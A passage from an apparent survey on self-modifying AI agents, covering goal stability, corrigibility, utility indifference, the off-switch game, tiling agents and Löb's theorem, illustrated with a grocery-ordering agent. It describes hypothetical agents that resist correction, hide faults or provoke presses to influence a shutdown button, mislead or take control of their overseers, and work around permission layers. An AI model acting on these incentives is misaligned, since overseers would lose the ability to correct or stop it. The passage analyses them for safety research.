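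Suppose the household allows half a litre of waste a week, and each version of the agent replaces the limit *x* with 0.5*x* + 0.35. The limit rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.65, then 0.675. Each change is half the size of the one before, so the limit converges to 0.7.

Now suppose the changes are 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on, with the *n*th change equal to 0.1/n. Each change is still smaller than the last, but the ratio of successive changes approaches 1, so no fixed *c* works. After 83 edits the limit has passed one litre, and with enough edits it will pass any number.

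Even in the first case, the limit settles 40% above the one the household set, which is not what the household wanted. If the first change has size *s*, the metagoal allows a total drift of up to *s*/(1 − *c*). For a first change of 0.1 litres, that is 0.2 litres when *c* is 0.5 and 1 litre when *c* is 0.9.

A true contraction would also lead to the same end point from any starting point. Under the rule 0.5x + 0.35, a household that began with a limit of two litres would end up at 0.7 as well. Goertzel applies the theorem to the probability distribution over the system's states, which include its goals, and argues that this distribution converges to the same equilibrium from any start. If so, the goals people first gave the system would make no difference in the long run. The metagoal's inequality is a weaker condition and does not imply this by itself.

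Goertzel expects changes to the goals to become small but never stop, because random events will keep disturbing them. He compares the system to a damped oscillator that receives random kicks. An oscillator has a spring that pulls it back to one place, but the metagoal compares each goal only with its recent predecessor, so it slows change without pulling the goal back to where it began. Random changes of 0.01 litres in either direction would typically move the limit about 0.1 litres in 100 edits and 1 litre in 10,000. A designer could add a pull toward the original goal by also limiting the distance from it, d(G(t), G(0)).

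Real edits would probably not meet the condition for long, because any edit to a written goal changes at least one word. If *d* counts changed words, *c* is 0.5 and the first edit changes 100 words, the eighth edit cannot change any. An agent that then switched from counting cartons to counting servings could not rewrite its goal in the new unit. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since deleting "don't" from "don't waste any" changes one word and reverses the instruction.

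Goertzel lists seven ways the method could fail, including a badly chosen measure, rare large shocks, and self-modifications that gradually work around the metagoal. He only sketches his proofs, and he hopes for a strong bias towards stability rather than a guarantee. Other versions of the metagoal let the goals keep changing at a moderate pace.

### How goal protection preserves mistakes

The realistic chess agent rejected "return 1" because its successor would have earned 1 by the old function instead of 6. Suppose the old function was a mistake and the designers want to replace it with the correct one. If the corrected version would also earn 0.1 a step by the old function, the agent has the same reason to refuse it. Telling the agent that the designers meant something else does not help, because it would judge that information by the old function too.

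Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what the designers would need instead. A corrigible agent meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

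Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deception or for blocking its off switch would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for methods that the definition of "deception" misses. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They want an agent that has no reason to resist correction.

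A small version of the problem involves an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal utility function, U_N, until someone presses the button, and then follow a second function, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The size of that reward affects whether the agent has a reason to influence the button press. Suppose normal operation gives the agent a utility of 6 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can hide a fault to cut the chance to 10%, or misbehave on purpose to raise it to 90%. Either action lowers its utility by 1, but only if nobody presses the button.

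| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide a fault | Misbehave on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | **4.7** | 2.3 |
| 6 | **6.0** | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.5 | **9.5** |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where both outcomes are worth about the same. But a reward that balances the outcomes now will no longer do so if the agent's prospects change.

### Making the agent indifferent to the button

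Utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). Armstrong imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A capable system would try to take control of the detonator unless the designers could make it indifferent to the explosion.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_S plus a correction when someone presses the button. The correction for an earlier action *a* is

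f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The first term adds the value the agent would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Pressing and not pressing then have equal expected value, so the agent will not give up any value to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the correction depends only on what it did before the press.

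The method gives the agent no reason to keep the button working, which is a particular problem for self-modification. Before any press, the agent behaves exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. If it is writing its successor and connecting the successor to the button would take one extra minute, it will skip the connection. If someone does press the button later, the utility correction compensates the agent in full, however much damage the successor does. Soares and colleagues doubt that they can fix this, because the balancing that makes the agent indifferent also causes the problem.

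The agent can also have a reason to press the button itself. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, which makes E[U_N | not pressed] equal to 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 on tails, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, since building the arm does not make the coin more likely to land heads.

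*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends the opposite design, an agent whose ultimate aim is to be shut down. If it escapes human control, it should switch itself off instead of doing harm, which would also warn people that its abilities had become dangerous. Soares and colleagues worry that such an agent would threaten people until they pressed the button, as in the bottom row of the table. Goldstein considers that problem less serious than they do, and notes that an agent with access to its own button would just press it. But an agent that has access from the start would shut itself down before ordering any milk. A designer who wants work done has to keep the button out of the agent's reach for a while, and during that time the agent has a reason to provoke someone into pressing it.

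### Making the agent unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, an amount the robot doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0.

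Suppose the grocery agent considers ordering 20 litres of milk for a party. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the household wants this (U = 5) and a 40% chance that it does not (U = −5). Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. If the agent waits, a rational household will allow the order if it wants the milk and stop it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. The off switch gives the agent information about what the household wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

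But people make mistakes, so the agent has to compare their judgement with its own. If the household decides wrongly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 3 − 5*q*, and the agent waits only if *q* is below 40%. If the agent were 95% sure that the household wanted the milk, it would wait only if *q* were below 5%. In this symmetrical example, the agent defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone.

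The incentive to wait therefore tends to fade as a system learns. A successor that has studied the household for years may be nearly certain what the household wants, and an agent that is completely certain will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. The original paper works out the effect of human error under simple assumptions about the agent's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops those assumptions and shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

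*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even when the person is perfectly rational, an agent may have a reason to disable its off switch if it and the person each see only part of the situation. Suppose the agent knows that the shop will be closed tomorrow and cannot tell the household in time. The household, not knowing this, would reasonably cancel today's order, so the agent serves it better by placing the order without asking. Simple attempts to encourage deference in such cases can backfire, according to the paper.

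Soares and colleagues raised a more basic objection a year before the off-switch game appeared. An agent can be unsure of the details of its goal and still be certain of a mistaken rule for working them out. If its goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, it might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by having the robot treat a person's decision to press the off switch as evidence of what that person wants. That answers the objection only if the designers chose the right rule for interpreting evidence, because the agent has no reason to let anyone correct that rule.

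Learning creates another problem for a self-modifying agent. Everitt and colleagues note that if learning replaces the agent's utility function, a realistic agent has an incentive to modify itself to stop learning, because it judges future goals by its present one. The off-switch game avoids this problem by keeping the agent's goal fixed as doing what the person values, and letting learning change only its beliefs about what that is.

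### What a benevolent goal leaves out

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent's willingness to accept correction matters even if its goal is good. An agent that considers its goal settled and trusts its own competence sees the human power to override it only as a risk. A goal of protecting people's welfare rules out killing them, but it doesn't rule out misleading the few who hold the veto, or making them so dependent on the system that they never use their veto.

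Clark estimates how much an agent would set back its own goal by taking control of its overseers. Suppose ten people oversee a system whose goal is to maximise the total welfare of a million. Even if taking control of the ten destroyed their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 100,000. Taking control would be worthwhile for the agent if it improved its results by more than that. In a family of four where both parents hold the veto, the same harm would halve the total.

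The calculation assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally, that only the overseers are harmed, and that the agent sees no benefit in being overseen. Clark thinks the argument is best challenged on the third assumption. An agent that expects people to catch some of its mistakes loses something valuable when it disables them, and this loss does not shrink as the population grows. Clark also acknowledges that researchers dispute how often real systems have such settled goals.

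The argument does not apply to agents with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they would not give up anything to influence the timing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reworks the off-switch game and argues for uncertainty, incomplete preferences, and utilities in which some values outweigh any amount of others.

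### Goals that only an authorised person can change

A designer can also control who may edit the goal. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a stack of five digitally signed layers. Each lower layer may narrow the ones above it but never override them. For the grocery agent, the stack might look like this:

| Layer | Example | Who may change it |
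|---|---|---|
| G₀, safety rules | Never buy without permission, and always obey the off switch | Nobody |
| G₁, founding mission | Keep the household supplied with groceries | The agent needs the owner's approval |
| G₂, owner's goal | Don't run out of milk, and waste at most half a litre a week | The owner |
| G₃, improvement goal | Order earlier before public holidays | The agent, within limits |
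| G₄, current task | Order two litres for Friday | Each new request sets it |

The agent may adopt a new improvement goal on its own only if the goal stays within the layers above, needs no extra permissions, has a measurable test of success and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. It needs the owner's approval to change its mission, its privacy policy, the people it serves or how much it may do without asking. A separate administrator controls the permissions, audit log, evaluator and shutdown mechanism, and the agent cannot write to them. If a policy is missing or the evaluator's result is uncertain, the system refuses the change.

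Yang's paper proposes a design but does not implement it, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design works. Omohundro and Goertzel would both expect it to fail against a sufficiently capable agent. Omohundro argues that an agent with a reason to modify itself will treat any barrier as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent without the restriction. Goertzel adds that it could persuade or bribe people to change the parts it cannot reach. These are good reasons not to rely on permissions alone, but they apply less to an agent that has little to gain from getting past the barrier. The layers therefore complement the work on incentives, since permissions can stop accidental changes, including those an ignorant agent makes, and uncertainty about the goal reduces the motive for deliberate ones.

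The top layer also has the original problem, because any mistake in a rule that nobody can change is permanent. For example, the household may one day want the agent to buy medicine in an emergency without waiting for permission. It would be safer to prevent the agent from changing the safety rules but let a small group of people revise them through a slower procedure, perhaps with two signatures and a delay.

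Signed layers give a clear way to tell an authorised revision from goal drift. If the parents raise the waste limit to one litre, the signed file records who changed it and when. If the agent begins to tolerate a litre of waste while the file still specifies half a litre, the goal has drifted. The signature would still be valid, so to detect the drift the household would have to rerun its original test cases and look for changed answers that no signed revision explains.

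A signature also cannot show whether the parents understood what they approved. If the agent recommended the higher limit without mentioning that its own ordering had become less accurate, the parents would have signed the change, but the agent would in effect have chosen its own goal. The parents should therefore get the facts behind any proposed goal change from sources other than the agent, starting with the measuring jug.

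## Proving that a successor will keep the goal

Most self-modifications don't change the text of the goal, so they don't need the parents' signature. The grocery agent might rewrite its ordering routine a hundred times a year, and the household needs some assurance that every version still works towards the same goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem gives this assurance only for an agent that always chooses the best action, which real agents don't do. A stricter validation gate would accept a change only if the current version can prove that the change serves the goal.

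### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical agent that rewrites its software only after proving that the rewrite would be useful. The agent starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for such a proof, starting from six kinds of axiom.

| Axioms | What they describe | In the grocery agent |
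|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory | The effect of adding 1 to a register |
| Reward | The cost of computing and acting, and the value of each input | A day without milk costs 10 |
| Environment | What the designer assumes about the world's responses | At least 95% of orders arrive within two days |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic and probability theory | The rule for adding expected values |
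| Initial state | The software the machine starts with | The ordering routine and the proof searcher |
| Utility | The goal | Maximise total reward over the machine's life |

The software has to contain a description of itself, which may seem to require an infinitely long program. It does not, because a program can print its own text. The usual utility function is the expected total reward from the present time *t* until the end of the machine's life at *T*,

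u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where *s* is the machine's state, Env is the state of the environment and r is the reward at each step. The machine rewrites itself as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques. Each one builds a proof line by line and proposes a replacement program, the *switchprog*. A technique can add only axioms, valid inferences and readings of the machine's own memory, so it cannot insert an invalid step.
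2. A technique that reaches a promising last line calls a checking routine. The routine tests whether that line is a target theorem, which has the form u(switch at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁).
3. If it is, and t₁ has not yet passed, the routine sets a "switch" bit to 1, waits until t₁ and hands control to the switchprog.
4. The switchprog may overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher. It cannot overwrite the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

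The searcher assigns each technique a probability, with higher probabilities for shorter techniques, and divides its time in proportion. It works in phases, and a technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. A short technique that finds a proof quickly will therefore succeed in an early phase.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal". The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of carrying on, which includes every better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose a rewrite is worth 6 now, but in an hour the searcher would find one worth 8, and the delay reduces that value by 1. Carrying on is then worth 7, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false and the machine waits.

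"Optimal" here means better than anything the machine's own searcher would go on to produce, not better than every possible program. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the result also depends on their being true. A false axiom that the shop never closes would be consistent with everything else in the table, yet it would let the machine prove that it can safely leave Saturday's order until Sunday.

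Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system which includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over some rewrites that are useful but can't be proved so. Schmidhuber expects many other rewrites to be easy to prove useful. In one of his examples it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is at least as good as staying at home. That is enough under a weaker version of the target theorem, which replaces ">" with "≥".

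### The guarantee covers the goal as written

The target theorem compares two values of *u* and makes no reference to what the designers wanted. If *u* subtracts a point for each discard recorded in the fridge log, the grocery agent can prove that a rewrite merging the entries would raise its utility. The proof is valid, and the rewrite is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense.

A Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It would therefore keep a mistaken function for the same reason as the chess agent that refused correction. *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function" and notes that an optimal rewrite can destroy the proof searcher, so the machine need not keep proving things. In Schmidhuber's example, the environment gives the most reward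 for repeating one pleasure-giving action as fast as possible, and the machine may delete most of its software.

In a lecture transcribed as Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber says that the machine makes its first change only if that change is provably useful given all the later changes it leads to. The proof must therefore account for any destructive changes the new software might go on to make. This correctly describes what the target theorem means, but it doesn't show that a machine could ever prove such a theorem about a successor that also acts on proofs. It took another decade for anyone to work out how hard that is.

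### A parent that cannot vouch for its child

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. MIRI's announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, defines "tiling" agents as ones that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

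According to the announcement, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted proofs, even though tests would be easier, because small risks add up over many changes. If each change has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the goal, the chance that at least one of 1,000 changes ruins it is about 63%. Proofs don't add an independent risk with each change. They can fail if the axioms are false, but all the changes share that one risk. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also expected early self-modification to happen inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for proofs to make sense.

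Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* explains the difficulty using a simple design. An untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof, in some logical system T, that the action is at least as good as a safe fallback. For the grocery agent, the fallback might be to repeat last week's order. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that, by the agent's own estimate of expected utility, it never does worse than the fallback.

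Now suppose that the proposed action is to build a successor of the same design, which also uses T. The parent needs a proof in T that this is at least as good as its own fallback, and can try to construct one like this:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its fallback or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If it takes its fallback, the parent loses nothing, because the parent has already proved that the successor's fallback is good enough.
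3. If it takes another action, there is a proof in T that this action is at least as good.
4. Therefore the action *is* at least as good.

The last step relies on the principle that whatever T proves about the successor's actions is true. A person who trusts T takes this step without noticing, but the parent has to take it inside T. The parent can't avoid the principle by checking each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will see things the parent has not and may be better at finding proofs. If the parent could work out all of those actions itself, it would have much less reason to build the successor.

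### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". The parent needs T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "this action is at least as good as the fallback". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed when this is possible:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. If T could prove such a statement for every claim that an action is at least as good as the fallback, it would also prove all of those claims, including the one about ordering 500 litres of milk. Taking φ to be "0 = 1" gives a version of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

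Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, derives the theorem from four conditions:

- **Necessitation.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **Distribution.** T proves that □(φ → ψ) implies □φ → □ψ.
- **Positive introspection.** T proves □φ → □□φ, so whatever is provable is provably provable.
- **Self-reference.** For any φ there is a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

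The proof is short. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. By self-reference, T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ).
2. By necessitation and distribution, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. Positive introspection supplies □ψ → □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ.
5. By self-reference again, □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. By necessitation, T proves □ψ.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give φ.

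This difficulty remains however clever the agent is, because the theorem limits which proofs exist in T, and a better prover can only find more of those. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named it the Löbian obstacle.

### Trust that runs out after seven rewrites

A parent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can prove that a successor with T₆ is safe, and that successor can approve one with T₅. After seven rewrites the agent has reached T₀ and can't approve another successor by this argument.

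Starting higher only delays the point at which the series ends. Each version also accepts fewer proofs than the one before, which is odd, since each is supposed to be an improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed this method, and Fallenstein and Soares call it unsatisfying, though possibly a step towards something better.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle in two ways. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same axioms. It also cannot prove that a proposed rewrite is strictly better than continuing to run unchanged, because it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unchanged machine could prove anything, and might by luck approve the best possible action.

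This obstacle does not rule out every rewrite. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever forever, while the machine's initial program spends a long time on preparations that bring no reward. Nothing the machine could prove later would lead to a better policy than pressing the lever now, and the successor does not act on proofs, so there are none to trust. The obstacle affects the more interesting case, where the successor continues to improve itself by proof.

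### The agent that never presses the button

The opposite approach is to give T an axiom that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves every statement, including 0 = 1. Fallenstein and Soares use an example to show that this is more than a technicality.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent has the goal of getting a button pressed, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave everything as it is, including its own code. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

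The household would have this problem if it asked its agent to clean out the fridge "at some point". A deadline would break the chain, since on the last day the agent has no successor to rely on, but the axioms would still be inconsistent.

An agent that reasons in ordinary ZFC presses the button at once, because it cannot prove that its successor will press it. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that anyone trying to remove the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back. At least two attempts to remove the obstacle did bring it back. The informal argument needs only enough trust in the successor, not formal proofs, so Fallenstein and Soares expect the problem to affect other kinds of agent too.

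### Trusting a successor about some statements only

An earlier result of Fallenstein's allows an unlimited number of rewrites by limiting what the agent can trust its successor about. It uses an infinite sequence of sound logical systems, in which each system Tₙ can prove that the next one, Tₙ₊₁, is right about statements of the form "for every number ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ(ℓ) for any particular ℓ.

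The permission rule from earlier, G(act → permitted), has the right form. It means that for every ℓ, the agent places no unpermitted order in its first ℓ steps, and a program can check that from a log. "The button gets pressed at some time" does not have this form, because no finite log can refute it. The response rule has the same problem unless it has a deadline. The restriction therefore excludes the kind of goal that led to procrastination, but it also means the method cannot guarantee that a successor will keep any goal that only has to be met eventually.

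It does allow trade-offs, provided that later rewards count for less. Suppose γₜ is the weight of step *t*, aₜ is the utility the new action would bring at that step and bₜ is what the fallback would bring, each between 0 and 1. The claim that the new action is at least as good, Σγₜaₜ ≥ Σγₜbₜ, is equivalent to a claim about all finite cut-off points *M* and *N*:

Σ(t ≤ M) γₜaₜ + Σ(t > M) γₜ ≥ Σ(t ≤ N) γₜbₜ.

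The left side assumes the new action gets the maximum score for everything after step *M*, and the right side assumes the fallback gets zero after step *N*. If the new action is worse, the inequality fails once *M* and *N* are large enough, so a finite calculation would show that it is worse. This works only if a computer can calculate all the quantities exactly, which is a strong assumption about a model of the world.

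Another method, model polymorphism, leaves the agent's level in the tower unspecified and requires a proof that works for any level. Parent and successor can then use the same text, whereas the first workaround had an agent at level 7 build a successor at level 6. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), the researcher Ramana Kumar describes the idea as proving an action safe for an arbitrary number of further steps, where the number is never given to the proof system.

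Kumar's team tried to do this in full detail, using Botworld, a toy environment for self-modifying agents, and a theorem prover for higher-order logic, which checks every step of a proof. Kumar called it a massive undertaking. The team built much of the infrastructure and learned what a complete proof and a prototype agent would take, but neither is described as finished in Creighton's interview. The attempt is still informative because a step that looks harmless in a paper may depend on the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids, and a theorem prover would reject that step.

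### Logics that drop one of Löb's conditions

Ahrenbach instead removes one of the four conditions from which the theorem follows. He points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief meet all four if they allow self-reference. The standard logic of belief also includes an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, so by Löb's theorem the agent believes one.

His two logics drop positive introspection, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. In its place, the stronger logic has an axiom that he calls Reasonable Belief. With B for "the agent believes" and K for "the agent knows", this is

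Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ.

The agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The weaker logic replaces the outer B with K. Ahrenbach warns against letting the agent believe that all its beliefs are knowledge, because that would restore positive introspection and, with it, Löb's theorem.

This blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but the logics still lead to a contradiction for agents that can refer to themselves. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true (Kφ → φ) and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Take a sentence S that is equivalent to "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true and the agent would not know it, so the agent does not know S. This conclusion is equivalent to S, so S is a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it. This contradiction, called the paradox of the knower, does not depend on positive introspection.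 Ahrenbach's soundness proof covers the language without such sentences, although he argues that any realistic agent must be able to handle them.

Even a repaired version would be of limited use for tiling. If an agent "believes" a statement when it has a proof, positive introspection must hold, because a program can check a finite proof and any system with enough arithmetic can prove that the check would succeed. Dropping positive introspection therefore requires a different notion of belief, and Ahrenbach does not show that an agent with such beliefs could approve a successor.

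### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might do better by being nearly certain of its successor. Paul Christiano, working with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, proposed a system in 2013 that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Its central principle is that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The system knows each of its probabilities to any finite precision but not exactly, which makes some paradoxes harmless. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below ½". If P(G) were below ½, the system would be certain of that and hence of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above ½, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. So P(G) must be exactly ½, and the system can't tell whether P(G) is below ½.

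The system avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox still arises in almost the same form. Replacing certainty with high probability did not remove the excessive trust.

According to the tiling paper's announcement, a further problem is that probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. One more observation can lower a probability from 99% to 10%, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns. This undermines the division between an untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier, because a suggester that leaves out inconvenient facts can make a bad plan look 99% safe, even though it cannot make an invalid proof valid. The agent's recommendation of a higher waste limit misled the parents in this way.

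An agent with limited computing power can't find the best successor, so it needs a standard for a good enough one. According to the announcement, accepting any successor that meets a threshold is too weak a standard. If the household's threshold is milk on 90% of days, an agent that manages 99% could approve a successor that manages only 90%. The announcement also describes Schmidhuber's rule for switching as underspecified, and leaves the problem open.

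Later tools made some progress. A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that lets an agent predict the behaviour of other agents, including copies of itself. The parent doesn't need to trust its successor because it can foresee everything the successor will do, but no real computer can predict this completely. A logical inductor is more realistic. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove them and improves those probabilities as it computes, so it can expect its future estimates to be better than its present ones without proving it. Kumar suggested in the interview with Creighton that logical inductors might solve the self-reference problem, and researchers have a limited tiling result for agents based on them.

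Some researchers have since left the logical approach. They consider expected value a better description of an agent than a rule that requires a proof for every action. They would also rather prove that a whole system keeps its safety properties through self-modification, under reasonable assumptions, and then test what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. This is more realistic but loses some of the appeal of proof. If every change carries a 0.1% risk, the risks still accumulate. The total stays small only if the risk shrinks quickly from one change to the next. If it started at 0.1% and halved with each change, for example, the total would never exceed 0.2%.

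### Self-models and the part that stays fixed

All these proofs assume that the agent has an exact description of its own software. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, examine whether language models have a similar description of themselves. They use Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it, to construct a program that simulates itself inside a virtual machine and tries out modifications there. They prove that this program is equivalent, in a defined sense, to a Gödel machine, so Schmidhuber's optimality result applies to it. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

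Zhang and colleagues review the evidence and find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models. The models can monitor and describe some of their own behaviour but lack complete access to the parameters that produce it. Zhang and colleagues present this as a judgement about today's architectures, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem. Some of the studies they rely on are from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may do better. But to meet the Gödel machine's requirement, a model would need a set of axioms from which its behaviour follows, which is far more than better self-reports would provide.

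Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that every modification needs a "supplement", a structure that the modification leaves unchanged and that lets someone identify the result as a new version of the old system. For ordinary software, people provide this structure from outside the program, with version control and signed releases.

Perrier represents the system with three operators. U updates the system, D distinguishes its parts, and R builds its self-representation from those distinctions. If UD = DU, labeling the parts before or after the update gives the same result, so the distinctions survive. For example, suppose D assigns label 1 to the goal file and label 2 to the ordering routine. In a simple version of the model, an update that only rescales each part gives UD = DU, but one that swaps their contents does not. After the swap, label 1 points to the ordering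 routine instead of the goal.

He then proves that the mismatch spreads. Writing [U, D] for UD − DU, he shows that

[U, R] = Σⱼ Aⱼ[U, D]Bⱼ,

where the Aⱼ and Bⱼ depend on how the system builds R from D. An update that disturbs the distinctions therefore also disturbs the system's picture of itself, unless the terms happen to cancel. A system that can edit its own evaluators and its own tests of identity may have nothing left by which to recognise its successor as itself.

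The algebra is sound and is essentially the product rule from calculus. The model is more doubtful, because it treats every self-modification as a linear operator, and Perrier does not show that real systems fit this description. His result doesn't determine which part a designer should hold fixed. Still, the work on tiling also supports the general idea, because the successors that are easiest to justify keep most of the parent's architecture.

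### Whether practical systems need such proofs

A commenter on the tiling paper's announcement objected that there may be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI system, so work on any one of them will probably be irrelevant. The commenter argued that one could just as well study how to keep the Chinese economy growing while it changes, or how to stop a chess program from adjusting itself into a worse player. The commenter thought it better to wait until the design of advanced AI was clearer.

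According to the announcement, the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but the formalism is useful for finding out what one is confused about. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power isn't enough to build a practical chess program, but someone who couldn't explain even that would have no hope of building one. In the discussion, the paper's defender adds that listing the properties the tiling design lacks would be worthwhile progress. AIXI had been useful in this way because its precise definition let people state exactly what was wrong with it, such as its incentive to seize control of its own reward.

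The commenter was largely right about the form AI would take. Today's self-modifying agents do not act on proofs about their successors, and the best-known descendants of the Gödel machine accept changes based on test results. The defence has held up better for the difficulties than for the solutions. Researchers found the non-monotonicity problem and the return of the procrastination paradox when they tried to replace proofs with probabilities, and an agent that approves its successor on the basis of shared judgement could run into either problem even if it contained no formal logic.

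Fallenstein and Soares also make a narrower case for proofs. They agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but think it is a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving systems to use it wherever they need very high confidence in what a successor's code will do.

A designer can often avoid the obstacle for that purpose. It arises when an agent has to justify a successor that will itself act on proofs in the same system, or has to replace its own verifier. If people keep the verifier on a separate machine, the agent does not have to justify it, but it also cannot improve it, and the household has to trust T without a proof. The household can then require a proof that each new ordering routine meets its contract. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the routine acts on a record of permission, not on theorems it proves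 itself. The household cannot get a similar proof about the language model that decides what to order, because nobody has axioms that connect the model's parameters to the amount of milk that goes sour.

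## Accepting changes on test results when no proof is available

Without axioms for its agent's language model, the household can only try out each new version and look at the results. Working self-modifying systems do the same with validation gates, which run a proposed version on a set of tasks and compare its score with a threshold or with the current version's score. Such a gate can test any change, including one to trained parameters, but the result covers only the tasks in the test and the conditions at the time.

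### The Darwin Gödel Machine

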